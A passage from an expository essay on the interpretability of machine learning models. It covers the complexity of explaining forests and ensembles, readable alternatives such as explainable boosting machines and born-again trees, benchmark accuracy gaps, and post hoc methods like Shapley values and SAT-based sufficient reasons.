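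Someone with none of the four features has zero points and gets the loan. To check whether they would have got it whatever their features were, we have to look for a combination that adds up to exactly 14, the total at which the bank refuses. Both 5 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 6 do, so the loan was not guaranteed. If the bank had used 13 instead, no combination would add up to it and everyone would get a loan.

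The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target, and it is NP-complete. Any list and target can replace the numbers above, so checking a sufficient reason for two linear models is coNP-complete, even though each model alone is a simple points system. Minimum change is NP-complete for the same kind of ensemble, because subset-sum remains NP-complete when the problem specifies how many numbers to use. Bassan and colleagues needed five linear models to prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

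As with counting, the problem is hard only when the numbers are long. With points as small as these, a program could list every total that occurs, so a pair of points systems with small whole numbers is not hard to check. The result is therefore less worrying than it sounds for a bank that rounds its weights.

### Forests with only a few trees

Trees behave differently from linear models when there are only a few of them. An applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and a program can go through all of them. Each possible combination describes a region of applicants who get the same decision. To find the minimum change, the program works out how many features the applicant would have to change to enter each region with the opposite decision. To count completions, it adds up the sizes of the regions.

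For any fixed number of trees, finding the minimum change, checking a sufficient reason, counting and computing Shapley values are all in P. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, as it already is for one tree, but a program can still quickly find a reason from which no feature can be dropped.

"In P" can be misleading here, because the number of trees is the exponent. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves, five have ten billion, and ten have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues also showed that probably no method keeps the number of trees out of the exponent. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. This helps a developer who can manage with three or four trees, but real forests often have hundreds. The conclusion also fails for the shallowest trees, since an unweighted vote of one-split trees is easy to explain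 however many there are, and a person may well find deep trees harder to read.

### Rules and short explanations

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier study that proved some of the results for forests. It also examines other models that people usually consider readable, such as decision sets and decision lists. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules with a default answer for cases that match no rule. In a decision list, the rules have a fixed order and the first one that applies decides the case.

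Checking whether a single decision set or list gives everyone the same answer is hard because its rules can express the formula from the forest example. "Lend to anyone with a job, to anyone with savings but no job, and to anyone without savings; otherwise refuse" is a decision set that never refuses anyone. With hundreds of rules, finding out whether anyone is refused can be as hard as any coNP problem. Decision sets therefore rank with forests by computational interpretability, although a refused applicant might find their rules much easier to read. An applicant who matches a rule also has a sufficient reason straight away, because the conditions of that rule are one, even if it is not the smallest.

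Ordyniak and colleagues also proved that for every kind of model, including networks, a program can find the minimum change in polynomial time if an explanation names at most k features to change and k is fixed. The program tries every set of up to k features. With 50 yes-or-no features and up to three changes, it runs the model at most 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,875 times, which is quick for most models. So although minimum change is NP-complete for networks and forests, a bank can easily find out whether one, two or three changes would have been enough for a refused applicant. Most people would have little use for a much longer explanation, such as one with 20 changes.

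Keeping sufficient reasons short does not help in the same way. In the forest example, checking the proposed reason was hard even though it was empty. A program can confirm a change by running the model on the changed application, but to confirm a sufficient reason it has to rule out every possible exception.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

Requiring sufficient reasons to hold only with a certain probability, such as 95 per cent, makes them less demanding but can make them harder to find. For a single decision tree, finding a strict reason from which no feature can be dropped is easy, but finding a probabilistic one is NP-hard.

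The difficulty is that adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose another applicant at the first bank has a job and savings but no guarantor. With nothing fixed, 62.5 per cent of combinations lead to a loan. If we fix only "no guarantor", this falls to 25 per cent, even though the applicant has no guarantor and gets the loan. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, at a set where dropping any one feature breaks the requirement but dropping several would not.

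Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that this problem disappears for explanations of the whole model. If we average the probability over all cases, adding a feature never lowers it, so dropping features one at a time works. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can do this in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including networks and forests. For explanations of a single case, the same task remains NP-hard for both networks and forests.

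An auditor could use this result to find a set of features that largely determines a network's decisions on last year's applications. But that set does not explain any individual decision, and it applies only to the applications in the dataset, whereas the forest proof covers every possible applicant.

### Why a forest's score is easier to explain than its vote

The table for ensembles lists computing Shapley values for forests as #P-hard. That result applies to the decision after the trees vote. The popular program TreeSHAP routinely computes exact Shapley values for large forests, but it does so for the sum or average of the trees' outputs, so the hardness result doesn't apply.

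The Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that a program can therefore compute the values for each tree separately and average them. The same method works within a tree, which is a sum with one term per leaf. Whether an applicant reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there, so the program can ignore the other features for that leaf.

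*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes TreeSHAP and a direct method whose running time grows with T × L × 2ᴹ for T trees, L leaves per tree and M features. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) shows TreeSHAP's running time growing with T × L × D² + M, where D is the depth of the trees. With 100 trees of depth three, eight leaves per tree and 20 features, the direct method needs about 840 million steps and TreeSHAP about 7,200, ignoring constant factors.

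Adding up the trees' Shapley values does not explain a decision made by vote, because the threshold is applied after the votes are added. In the five-tree forest that lends to everyone, the average number of votes for the loan is 3.25 if all four kinds of applicant are equally common. An applicant with a job and savings gets three. The Shapley values of the number of votes are +0.125 for the job and −0.375 for the savings, which together account for the difference of −0.25. For the decision, both values are zero, because the forest never refuses anyone. A bank that reported the values for the number of votes would suggest that savings had hurt the applicant's chances, when they had no effect on the outcome.

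To establish that the second pair is zero, a program has to check that the formula is always true, which is hard in general. TreeSHAP avoids this problem by computing Shapley values for the score instead of the lending decision. These values are appropriate if the bank uses the score itself, for example to set an interest rate. If the bank only lends or refuses, they can mislead the applicant.

For linear models too, the Shapley values of the score are easy to compute if the features are independent, but those of the decision can be hard to compute. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), computing Shapley values with independent features is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, but with some kinds of dependent features it is intractable even for linear regression.

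### Kernel machines

The classifications above include support vector machines only when they are linear, in which case the results for linear models apply. For other kernels, most published results are about Shapley values of the score.

The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses this structure to compute exact Shapley values for all features in time that grows with the square of the number of features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes nearly exact values much faster. Both methods remove a feature by replacing its factor with 1. A factor is 1 only if the applicant has the same value as the support vector, so removing debt treats the applicant as if their debt matched that of every past borrower in the formula at once, which is impossible unless all those borrowers had the same debt. Neither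 method needs data on other applicants, but their results are not comparable with Shapley values that average over the data.

The points example gives a partial answer for the other questions. We can merge the two linear models into one score:

score = (points − 14)² − 0.5

The score is negative only for applicants with exactly 14 points, so this single formula makes the same decisions as the two-model vote. Multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of features and products of two features, which a support vector machine with a degree-two polynomial kernel can represent. Checking a sufficient reason for such a machine is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for a neural network, although a person can easily read the formula when it has only four features.

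## Which combinations of models stay readable, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Forests and stacked models are hard to read, but some combinations of models are not. If the bank averages the scores of several linear regressions, the result is as easy to read as any one of them.

### Averages and votes of linear models

Suppose a bank trains two linear models on different samples of its past loans. The first model is the original loan score. The applicant again earns 40,000 euros, owes 15,000 and has been in the job for two years.

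| | Constant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1.0 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Model 2 | −0.6 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | −0.8 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The average of the two scores is 0.05, and a single formula with the averaged weights gives the same number. This works for every applicant because the average of two multiples of debt is another multiple of debt. Averaging a hundred such models would still produce a single formula with one constant and three weights.

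The average can still be explained because it is a linear formula, but this also limits how much the bank can gain in accuracy. The average can express only rules that a single linear regression could, which excludes the currency rule. On the bank's past loans, its squared error cannot be lower than that of one regression fitted to all of them by least squares. A forest, by contrast, can express rules that none of its trees could, which makes it both more accurate and harder to read.

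If the bank averages the scores from several logistic regressions, the result is another logistic regression, but averaging their probabilities does not give one. For example, scores of 4 and 0 average 2. The corresponding probabilities, 98.2 and 50 per cent, average 74.1 per cent, which is the probability for a score of about 1.05.

Combining linear models by majority vote does not produce a single linear formula. Suppose model A approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 euros, model B anyone who owes at most 10,000, and model C anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20,000. The bank follows the majority.

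| Income | Debt | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Lend |
| 35,000 | 15,000 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

The last applicant is halfway between the other two. Under a single linear model, this person's score would be the average of the other two, so if both passed, this applicant would pass too. No linear model can therefore match the vote. If the bank had added up the three models' scores instead of counting votes, the result would again be a linear formula: 2 × income − 2 × debt − 50, with both amounts in thousands.

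### One curve per feature

Boosted trees can also merge into something readable if each tree has only one split. The late-payment model had three such trees. Starting from 7 days, the two debt trees move the prediction up or down by 4 and 0.75 days, and the guarantor tree moves it by 1.5. Collecting the terms by feature gives

days late = 7 ± 4.75 for debt ∓ 1.5 for a guarantor

A borrower with high debt and a guarantor gets 7 + 4.75 − 1.5 = 10.25 days, the same total as the three trees give. The formula no longer shows which tree came first, so readers don't have to interpret later trees as corrections to earlier ones.

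The same step works for any number of trees. If tree t tests only feature j(t), the model is

F(x) = β₀ + Σₜ hₜ(x_j(t)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where β₀ is a constant, hₜ is the output of tree t, and each f is the sum of the trees that test that feature. Suppose three trees add 2 days for debts above 5,000 euros, 3 days above 12,000 and 1 day above 20,000. Together they make a staircase with heights of 0, 2, 5 and 6 days. A thousand trees on ten features still give just ten staircases. The result is an additive model, like the support vector machines with a separate kernel for each feature.

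A tree that tests both debt and the guarantor breaks this pattern, because its output depends on the two together and cannot be added to the curve for either one. The formula can still include it as a separate function of both.

### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is built this way. The training program takes the features in turn, fits a small tree on one feature to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of it to that feature's curve. It repeats this many times and then adds functions for selected pairs of features:

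score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pair function as a coloured map. The currency rule needs a pair function because its answer depends on the loan and the salary together. For each applicant, the bank can list the value of every term, and these values add up exactly to the score.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) measured what the pairs contribute on several public datasets. The figures below are typical errors (root mean square), so lower is better. XGBoost is the gradient-boosting program whose trees combine several features.

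| Model | Bicycle hire | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 | 0.728 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | 40.6 | 0.469 |

On the bicycle data, the pairs halve the error. Koike attributes this to strong interactions between the features. For example, the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work that day. XGBoost is still clearly better on this data, but it has no advantage on house prices.

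The program does not search for interactions among three features, although a user can specify them. Suppose a loan is risky when exactly one or all three of three equally common conditions hold. The bank learns nothing about the risk from any two of them, so no collection of curves and pair maps can represent the rule. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such higher-order interactions dominate.

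Krishnamoorthy gives breast cancer diagnosis as an example of such an interaction, because the size of cell nuclei, the irregularity of their borders and the variation in their texture may matter jointly. Yet in Krishnamoorthy's tests on breast cancer data, the EBM did best of the six models, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.993 for XGBoost, so a model does not always need an interaction to predict well, even when the interaction exists. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

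### Are the curves really readable?

Krishnamoorthy also objects that EBMs are laborious to audit, because each curve can have hundreds of steps. If every step counts as a condition to check, the EBM for the breast cancer data had 12,593 conditions for 30 features, and XGBoost had 1,478. The EBM had fewer conditions than XGBoost on nine of the 12 datasets. The EBMs averaged 13,597 conditions across all 12 and XGBoost averaged 1,773, but most of the EBM average comes from one dataset of brain recordings with 178 features.

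A step in a curve also counts the same as a test in a tree, though a person can take in a smooth curve with 400 steps at a glance but has to follow 400 tests in different trees one by one. Koike objects that the curves often aren't smooth. In an EBM trained on Titanic passengers, the curves for age and fare are so irregular that the trend is hard to see or compare with what historians know. There can also be many maps, since the default setting in these tests allows five pairs per feature, or up to 65 maps for the 13 features of the bicycle data.

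Koike's alternative restricts every pair function to a single smooth hill or valley. A version for the Titanic data has three. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the last raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. With 15 hills and valleys, the error was 66.0 on the bicycle data and 0.589 on house prices, so the simpler shapes make the model less accurate than an EBM with pairs. An auditor who only has to check a few terms may find the simplicity worth the lost accuracy.

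### Replacing a forest with one exact tree

A bank that already has a forest can look for a readable model to replace it. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. Their program divides the feature space at every threshold the forest uses, so that the forest's answer is constant within each cell. It then works through blocks of cells. If every cell in a block has the same answer, one leaf is enough. Otherwise, the program tries different splits, keeps the one that leads to the shallowest tree, and stores the result in case the same block comes up again.

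This problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree matches the forest. For small forests, the program still finds the best tree. Vidal and colleagues used forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, on six datasets. These are some of the average sizes:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar signals | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
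| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The exact trees had an average depth of 9.3, so a person can follow one path even when the whole tree is far too large to read. That path also applies to the forest's decision, though like any other path it may contain unneeded tests. Minimizing the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the average from 567 leaves to 227, but made the trees deeper.

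Many of the leaves cover cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every split that has no training case on one of its sides. The pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, so it could give an unusual applicant a different answer. On new cases it was almost as accurate as the forest, averaging 80.3 per cent against 80.4.

Vidal and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a forest clearly beat an ordinary decision tree. For each one, a single tree with nearly the forest's accuracy existed, but ordinary training had not found it. This suggests that some of a forest's advantage comes from how it searches for a rule rather than from the rule's form. The evidence covers only small forests, and the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees an exact match with the forest, but its trees had about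 20 per cent more leaves than the smallest possible.

### Representative and source-disjoint trees

Artificial representative trees do not have to match the forest exactly. The program starts with every one-split tree that uses a split from the forest and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the forest's trees. It then adds splits one at a time as long as this distance falls. The distance can be based on the trees' predictions or just on the features they test. Mairhöfer and colleagues used the feature-based distance in their main experiments, so their trees use similar features to the forest but are not guaranteed to make similar predictions.

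Mairhöfer and colleagues used these representative trees as prediction models in their own right and compared them with ordinary single trees. The errors were similar on most of 21 benchmark datasets, but the ordinary trees did slightly better on a few, and also at predicting a blood-sugar measure in 3,683 people from an American health survey. When the researchers repeated the training on different parts of the survey data, the representative trees tested nearly the same features every time, while the ordinary trees varied much more. A doctor using a representative tree would therefore be less likely to get a different explanation just because the sample had changed.

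Krishnamoorthy's source-disjoint ensemble does not copy a forest at all. It learns from the original data in three stages:

1. The program prepares a list of possible inputs, including the original features and simple conditions on one or two of them.
2. It grows a few shallow trees in sequence, and once a tree has used a feature, no later tree may use it.
3. It discards the trees' output values and fits new ones together in a single logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero.

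If one tree uses debt, no other tree can apply a different debt threshold. Each prediction is the sum of one leaf value from each tree, plus terms for inputs that no tree used. The drawback of this restriction is that a feature that interacts with several others must share a tree with all of them, or the model loses some of those interactions.

On the 12 datasets, these models had an average of 72 conditions. Their average AUC was 0.830, against 0.838 for XGBoost and 0.837 for random forests. XGBoost did better on 11 datasets and tied on the other, so the loss in AUC is small but consistent. The EBMs had the highest average, 0.853. Nearly all of these datasets are small, which leaves little data for learning complicated interactions.

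### Breiman's case and Rudin's reply

These results bear on an old dispute over whether a model has to be opaque to predict well. Breiman gave the classic argument in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He contrasted statisticians who assume a fairly simple formula for how the data arose and interpret its weights with those who treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman favoured the second culture. He argued that if a formula predicts poorly, conclusions from its weights may be wrong, and that the most accurate models are rarely simple. His main example was the random forest, which he graded best for prediction and worst for interpretability. He advised researchers to find an accurate model first, then look for ways to extract information from it.

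Rudin replied in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, urging developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and have meaningful features. People who can read a model can also find and correct mistakes in the data, which may make the final system more accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, repeats the claim that most methods have similar accuracy on tabular data (rows and columns, like the bank's loan records).

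The word "similar" can hide a disagreement about what counts as a small difference. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose always giving the most common answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the best complex model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of that improvement would be wrong 12 per cent of the time. Rudin could fairly call the difference of two percentage points negligible, and Breiman could reply that the simple model makes a fifth more mistakes.

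### How large is the gap on tabular data?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, a public benchmark that researchers keep up to date. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. It rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means a model should beat its rival on ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

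As of November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) rates 99 model versions, including the EBM and Kumo-Tabular. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training.

| Model | All 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets | 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
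| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 1,422 | 1,340 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 1,105 | 1,268 |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 1,130 | 1,151 |

Regression here means predicting a number, such as a price, and classification means predicting a category. By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 60 per cent of classification datasets and 86 per cent of regression datasets. The EBM should beat the random forest on about 66 per cent of classification datasets, and the two are roughly level in regression. The random forest, which Breiman graded best for prediction, therefore no longer outperforms the EBM, the best-known readable model. He compared it with single trees, before the EBM existed.

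Elo ratings count wins but not their margins. TabArena therefore also uses "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than that of the model in question. Average improvability in regression is 16.9 per cent for the EBM, 11.3 for XGBoost and 0.7 for Kumo-Tabular. In classification, the figures are 22.7, 20.5 and 5.7. A rough conversion of these averages into errors puts the EBM's error about 7 per cent above XGBoost's in regression and 3 per cent above it in classification, but around 20 per cent above Kumo-Tabular's in both.

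A 20 per cent difference in error can still be a small difference in practice. For yes-or-no outcomes the benchmark uses the AUC, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 removes 20 per cent of the remaining error. Whether that matters depends on how many decisions it changes and how serious each mistake is.

Rudin's claim holds up well against the boosted trees that were standard when she made it, at least in classification. Newer foundation models have widened the accuracy gap. In 2025, the top three models on TabArena were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and the boosting program LightGBM. Their strongest versions now score between 1,410 and 1,476 points, against 1,254 for the strongest EBM. The leading foundation models score about 500 points higher than those three.

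These figures are only rough estimates of the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. The regression ratings come from only 13 datasets, and the EBM's true rating on regression could plausibly be almost 200 points lower. Erickson and colleagues tested the models without constructing new features for each task. Rudin assumes meaningful features, and a specialist who adds a good one may help a readable model more than an opaque one that could have found the pattern without it. The benchmark also does not check whether a tuned EBM has smooth curves or few enough pairs for a person to read.

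A bank also cannot easily tell in advance how much accuracy it would lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best, and linear models were near the bottom. Properties of a dataset, such as how close it is to linear, helped to predict which method would do well. In classification, most methods had similar results and these properties were little help. The study did not test opaque models, but it shows that the choice of readable model can matter a great deal. Comparing a neural network with a linear regression may overstate the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because an EBM might have closed much of the gap.

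### Images and text

For images and text, nobody has shown that a readable model can match the accuracy of the best opaque ones. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 features, and no pixel has a meaning of its own. If a cat moves slightly to the left, most of the pixel values change, but the picture still shows a cat. An additive model with a curve for each pixel cannot capture this, and adding a term for each pair of pixels would mean about 800 million more terms, too many for anyone to read. With text, a linear model can give each word a readable weight, but then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

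Rudin and her colleagues state in their 2021 survey that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. Such models often compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples and add up the similarities. A reader can see that a bird's head resembles the head of a known species, but a deep network calculates the resemblance, and its weights are as hard to read as any other network's. The final sum is readable, as are the weights of a stacked model, but in both cases the inputs come from models that are not readable. Weight-sparse language models make more of the calculation readable, but at a given size they predict text less accurately than ordinary ones.

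## What do explanations computed after training restore?

If no readable model is accurate enough, a bank or hospital can keep an opaque one and compute explanations for it afterwards. The original loan score gave a refused applicant the full calculation, the contribution of each feature and the change that would have reversed the decision. A post hoc method usually returns only one of these. Belle and Papantonis list two kinds of method for all three opaque families: simpler models that imitate the opaque one, and scores for the influence of each feature. Logic solvers add a third kind, which gives a sufficient reason in place of the path through a tree.

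### A simpler model that imitates the original

A bank that uses a random forest can run it on thousands of applications and train a small decision tree on the forest's answers instead of the real outcomes. Fidelity usually means the share of cases in which the tree and the forest agree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an early version of her 2019 article, points out that a substitute that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. An applicant can't tell whether their explanation is one of the wrong ones.

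A substitute model may also disagree with the original on the cases that matter most. If a random forest refuses 10 per cent of loan applicants, the rule "lend to everyone" agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but explains none of the refusals. Belle and Papantonis note that developers mostly judge a substitute by comparing its accuracy with the original's. This is an even weaker test than measuring how often the two agree, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on 20 per cent of cases if they make their mistakes on different people.

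A substitute that gives the same answers as the original model may still use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a substitute could use race and still reproduce most of the predictions. Race would then appear in the explanation even though the original model did not use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin suggests calling such substitutes "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

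A small substitute may also fail to match the original closely. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) compares a single readable tree with 500 boosted trees at predicting household income from an American survey. The single tree explained 28 per cent of the variation in income among new respondents, and the boosted trees explained 55 per cent. A close imitation of the boosted trees would predict about as well as they do, so this tree cannot be one. A better tree of the same size may exist, as Vidal and colleagues found for small forests.

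### Credit for features that work only together

Shapley values restore something like the last column of the loan table. They give each feature one contribution, averaged over all the orders in which we can fix the features.

The currency rule shows what this leaves out. Suppose all four kinds of borrower are equally common and the score is −x₁x₂, so the average score is 0. A borrower with a loan in euros and a salary in francs scores 1. Fixing only the loan currency leaves the average at 0, because half of all borrowers are paid in each currency. The same happens if we fix only the salary currency. Fixing the second currency raises the average from 0 to 1, so whichever currency we fix second is credited with the full 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each currency 0.5.

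A different model, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, has the same Shapley values for this borrower:

| | −x₁x₂ | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the loan currency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the salary currency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score now | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the loan in francs | −1 | 0 |
| Score with the salary in euros | −1 | 0 |
| Score with both changed | 1 | −1 |

In the first model, neither currency alone affects the average score, while in the second, each contributes half a point whatever the other is. A borrower who sees only "0.5 and 0.5" cannot tell the two models apart, although changing both currencies would leave the score at 1 in the first model and lower it to −1 in the second. The Shapley values correctly divide the score between the currencies, but they do not show how it would change if the currencies did.

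For models that TreeSHAP cannot handle, developers often use KernelSHAP, which needs only the ability to run the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP runs the model with different sets of features fixed and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. If every possible set is included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. But 20 features have more than a million sets, so the program usually samples them and returns an estimate.

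### Two methods for kernel machines

For support vector machines, *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) could only approximate the Shapley values. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* gives an exact method for the Gaussian kernel. In a speed test, this method handled 1,000 features, while going through every set of features handled at most 20 within 20 seconds.

Applied to the Gaussian currency machine, this method also gives each currency 0.5. But it rests on a finer breakdown, which has a separate term for every set of features:

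term for a set = Σ αᵢ yᵢ × (product of Kⱼ − 1 over the features j in the set)

Kⱼ is the kernel factor for feature j. It is 1 if the new borrower has the same currency as past case i, and about 0.37 otherwise. For the loan currency alone, the two past cases that differ are one risky and one safe loan, so they cancel out and the term is 0. The same is true of the salary currency. For the pair, only the past case that differs in both currencies contributes, and its term is 2.5 × (0.37 − 1)², or about 1. The whole score therefore comes from the combination of the two currencies, which the Shapley values do not show. With two features, a bank could print all three terms, but with ten features there are 1,023.

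Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, instead rewrite the machine as a network with three layers. Each unit in the first layer compares the new case with two support vectors, one from each class, using a weighted sum of the features. The next two layers combine the results with a smooth maximum and a smooth minimum. If the constant b is zero, the output works out as

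g(x) = (1/γ) × log(P / N)

where P adds up αᵢK(xᵢ, x) over the support vectors with positive labels and N does the same for those with negative labels. The original score is P − N. Both formulas are positive exactly when P is larger than N, so every decision stays the same.

Bley and colleagues divide g among the features by tracing it back through the layers. This step is approximate because it treats the share of each pair of support vectors as constant near the case. They tested the results on 11 datasets by removing features in order of supposed importance and recording how soon the decision changed. Scores range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. Their method came first on six datasets and second on two. On breast images it scored 0.040, compared with 0.185 for the next best method, but on car ratings Shapley values did better, scoring 0.023 to its 0.058.

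The method takes about as long as running the machine twice. The Shapley values in the comparison came from only ten random orders of the features, so a slower calculation with more orders might have done better.

A good score in this test shows that a method finds the features that can change a decision, but not that it explains how they work together. In the currency example, this method must also give both currencies equal credit because of symmetry. To find interactions, Bley and colleagues plotted the attributions of many cases side by side. For white wines with little chloride, their machine predicted the best quality at moderate sugar levels. In wines with more chloride, extra sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality, a difference that one wine's attributions would not have revealed.

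### Exact reasons for a forest's decision

Shapley values divide a score among the features, while a sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees a decision. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) finds such reasons with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions or proves that none exist. In the paper's example, three trees vote on whether a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 has heart disease.

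| Tree | When it votes yes | Vote for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked arteries and chest pain | Yes |
| 2 | Poor circulation and a weight above 75 | No |
| 3 | With poor circulation, if there is chest pain; with good circulation, if there are blocked arteries | Yes |

The program finds a sufficient reason in four steps:

1. It translates the trees and the majority vote into logical conditions, and adds the condition that the forest answers no.
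2. It fixes all of this patient's values. The solver finds no solution, because the forest answers yes for this patient.
3. It lets the weight vary. There is still no solution, so the weight is not needed. The same is true of circulation.
4. It lets chest pain vary. Now the solver finds a patient for whom the forest answers no, so chest pain has to stay. The same is true of blocked arteries.

The reason is therefore "blocked arteries and chest pain". Tree 3 tested this patient's circulation, but if the circulation had been good, the tree would have tested for blocked arteries and still voted yes. Someone reading the paths separately could easily miss this.

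*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features, although finding the smallest reason takes a more complicated search. Each check can be very slow in the worst case, but Izza and Marques-Silva rarely ran into this. They used a laptop to test forests of 100 trees on 32 datasets with up to 64 features. The average time per explanation was under a second on all but three datasets. On one of those three, which had 64 features and ten classes, the average was 2.8 seconds and the longest run took 14.6 seconds. Their program was faster than Anchor, a popular method without guarantees, in 8,438 of 8,746 cases.

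A more recent comparison by Takemura and colleagues supports this result. With a limit of 100 seconds, the SAT-based program PyXAI found a sufficient reason for a forest's decision in every case, while their own logic solver did so in 57.7 per cent. Listing every explanation is much harder, and PyXAI listed all the minimal sets of changes that could reverse a forest's decision in only 42.6 per cent of cases.

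*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) makes it easier to list all the sufficient reasons for a decision by first translating the whole forest into a logical circuit. On 19 datasets, the translation took between half a second and 53 minutes for each class. Listing the reasons for a decision then took less than a second on average for 15 of the datasets. On radar data with 34 features, it took 77 seconds, and a decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average, even though the forest had only 16 trees.

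A bank with hundreds of true reasons for a decision could give an applicant one that leaves out a feature the bank would rather not discuss. The shortest changes that reverse the forest's decisions are more manageable, because they involved fewer than two features on average in every dataset Ji and Darwiche used.

Solvers can also find sufficient reasons for boosted trees, but *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that these reasons guarantee only the predicted class, not the model's confidence. The same reason for refusing a loan may therefore apply both to applicants who narrowly missed approval and to those who were nowhere near it.

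### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin begins her general argument against post hoc methods by claiming that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model in every case, we could use the explanation and discard the model. If we still need the model, the explanation must sometimes be wrong.

This argument applies to substitutes that imitate a whole model. It also applies to the exact trees that Vidal and colleagues built for small forests, because the smaller trees could replace their forests and the larger ones are no simpler than the forests they match. The layered network that Bley and colleagues built also reproduces every decision but is no easier to read.

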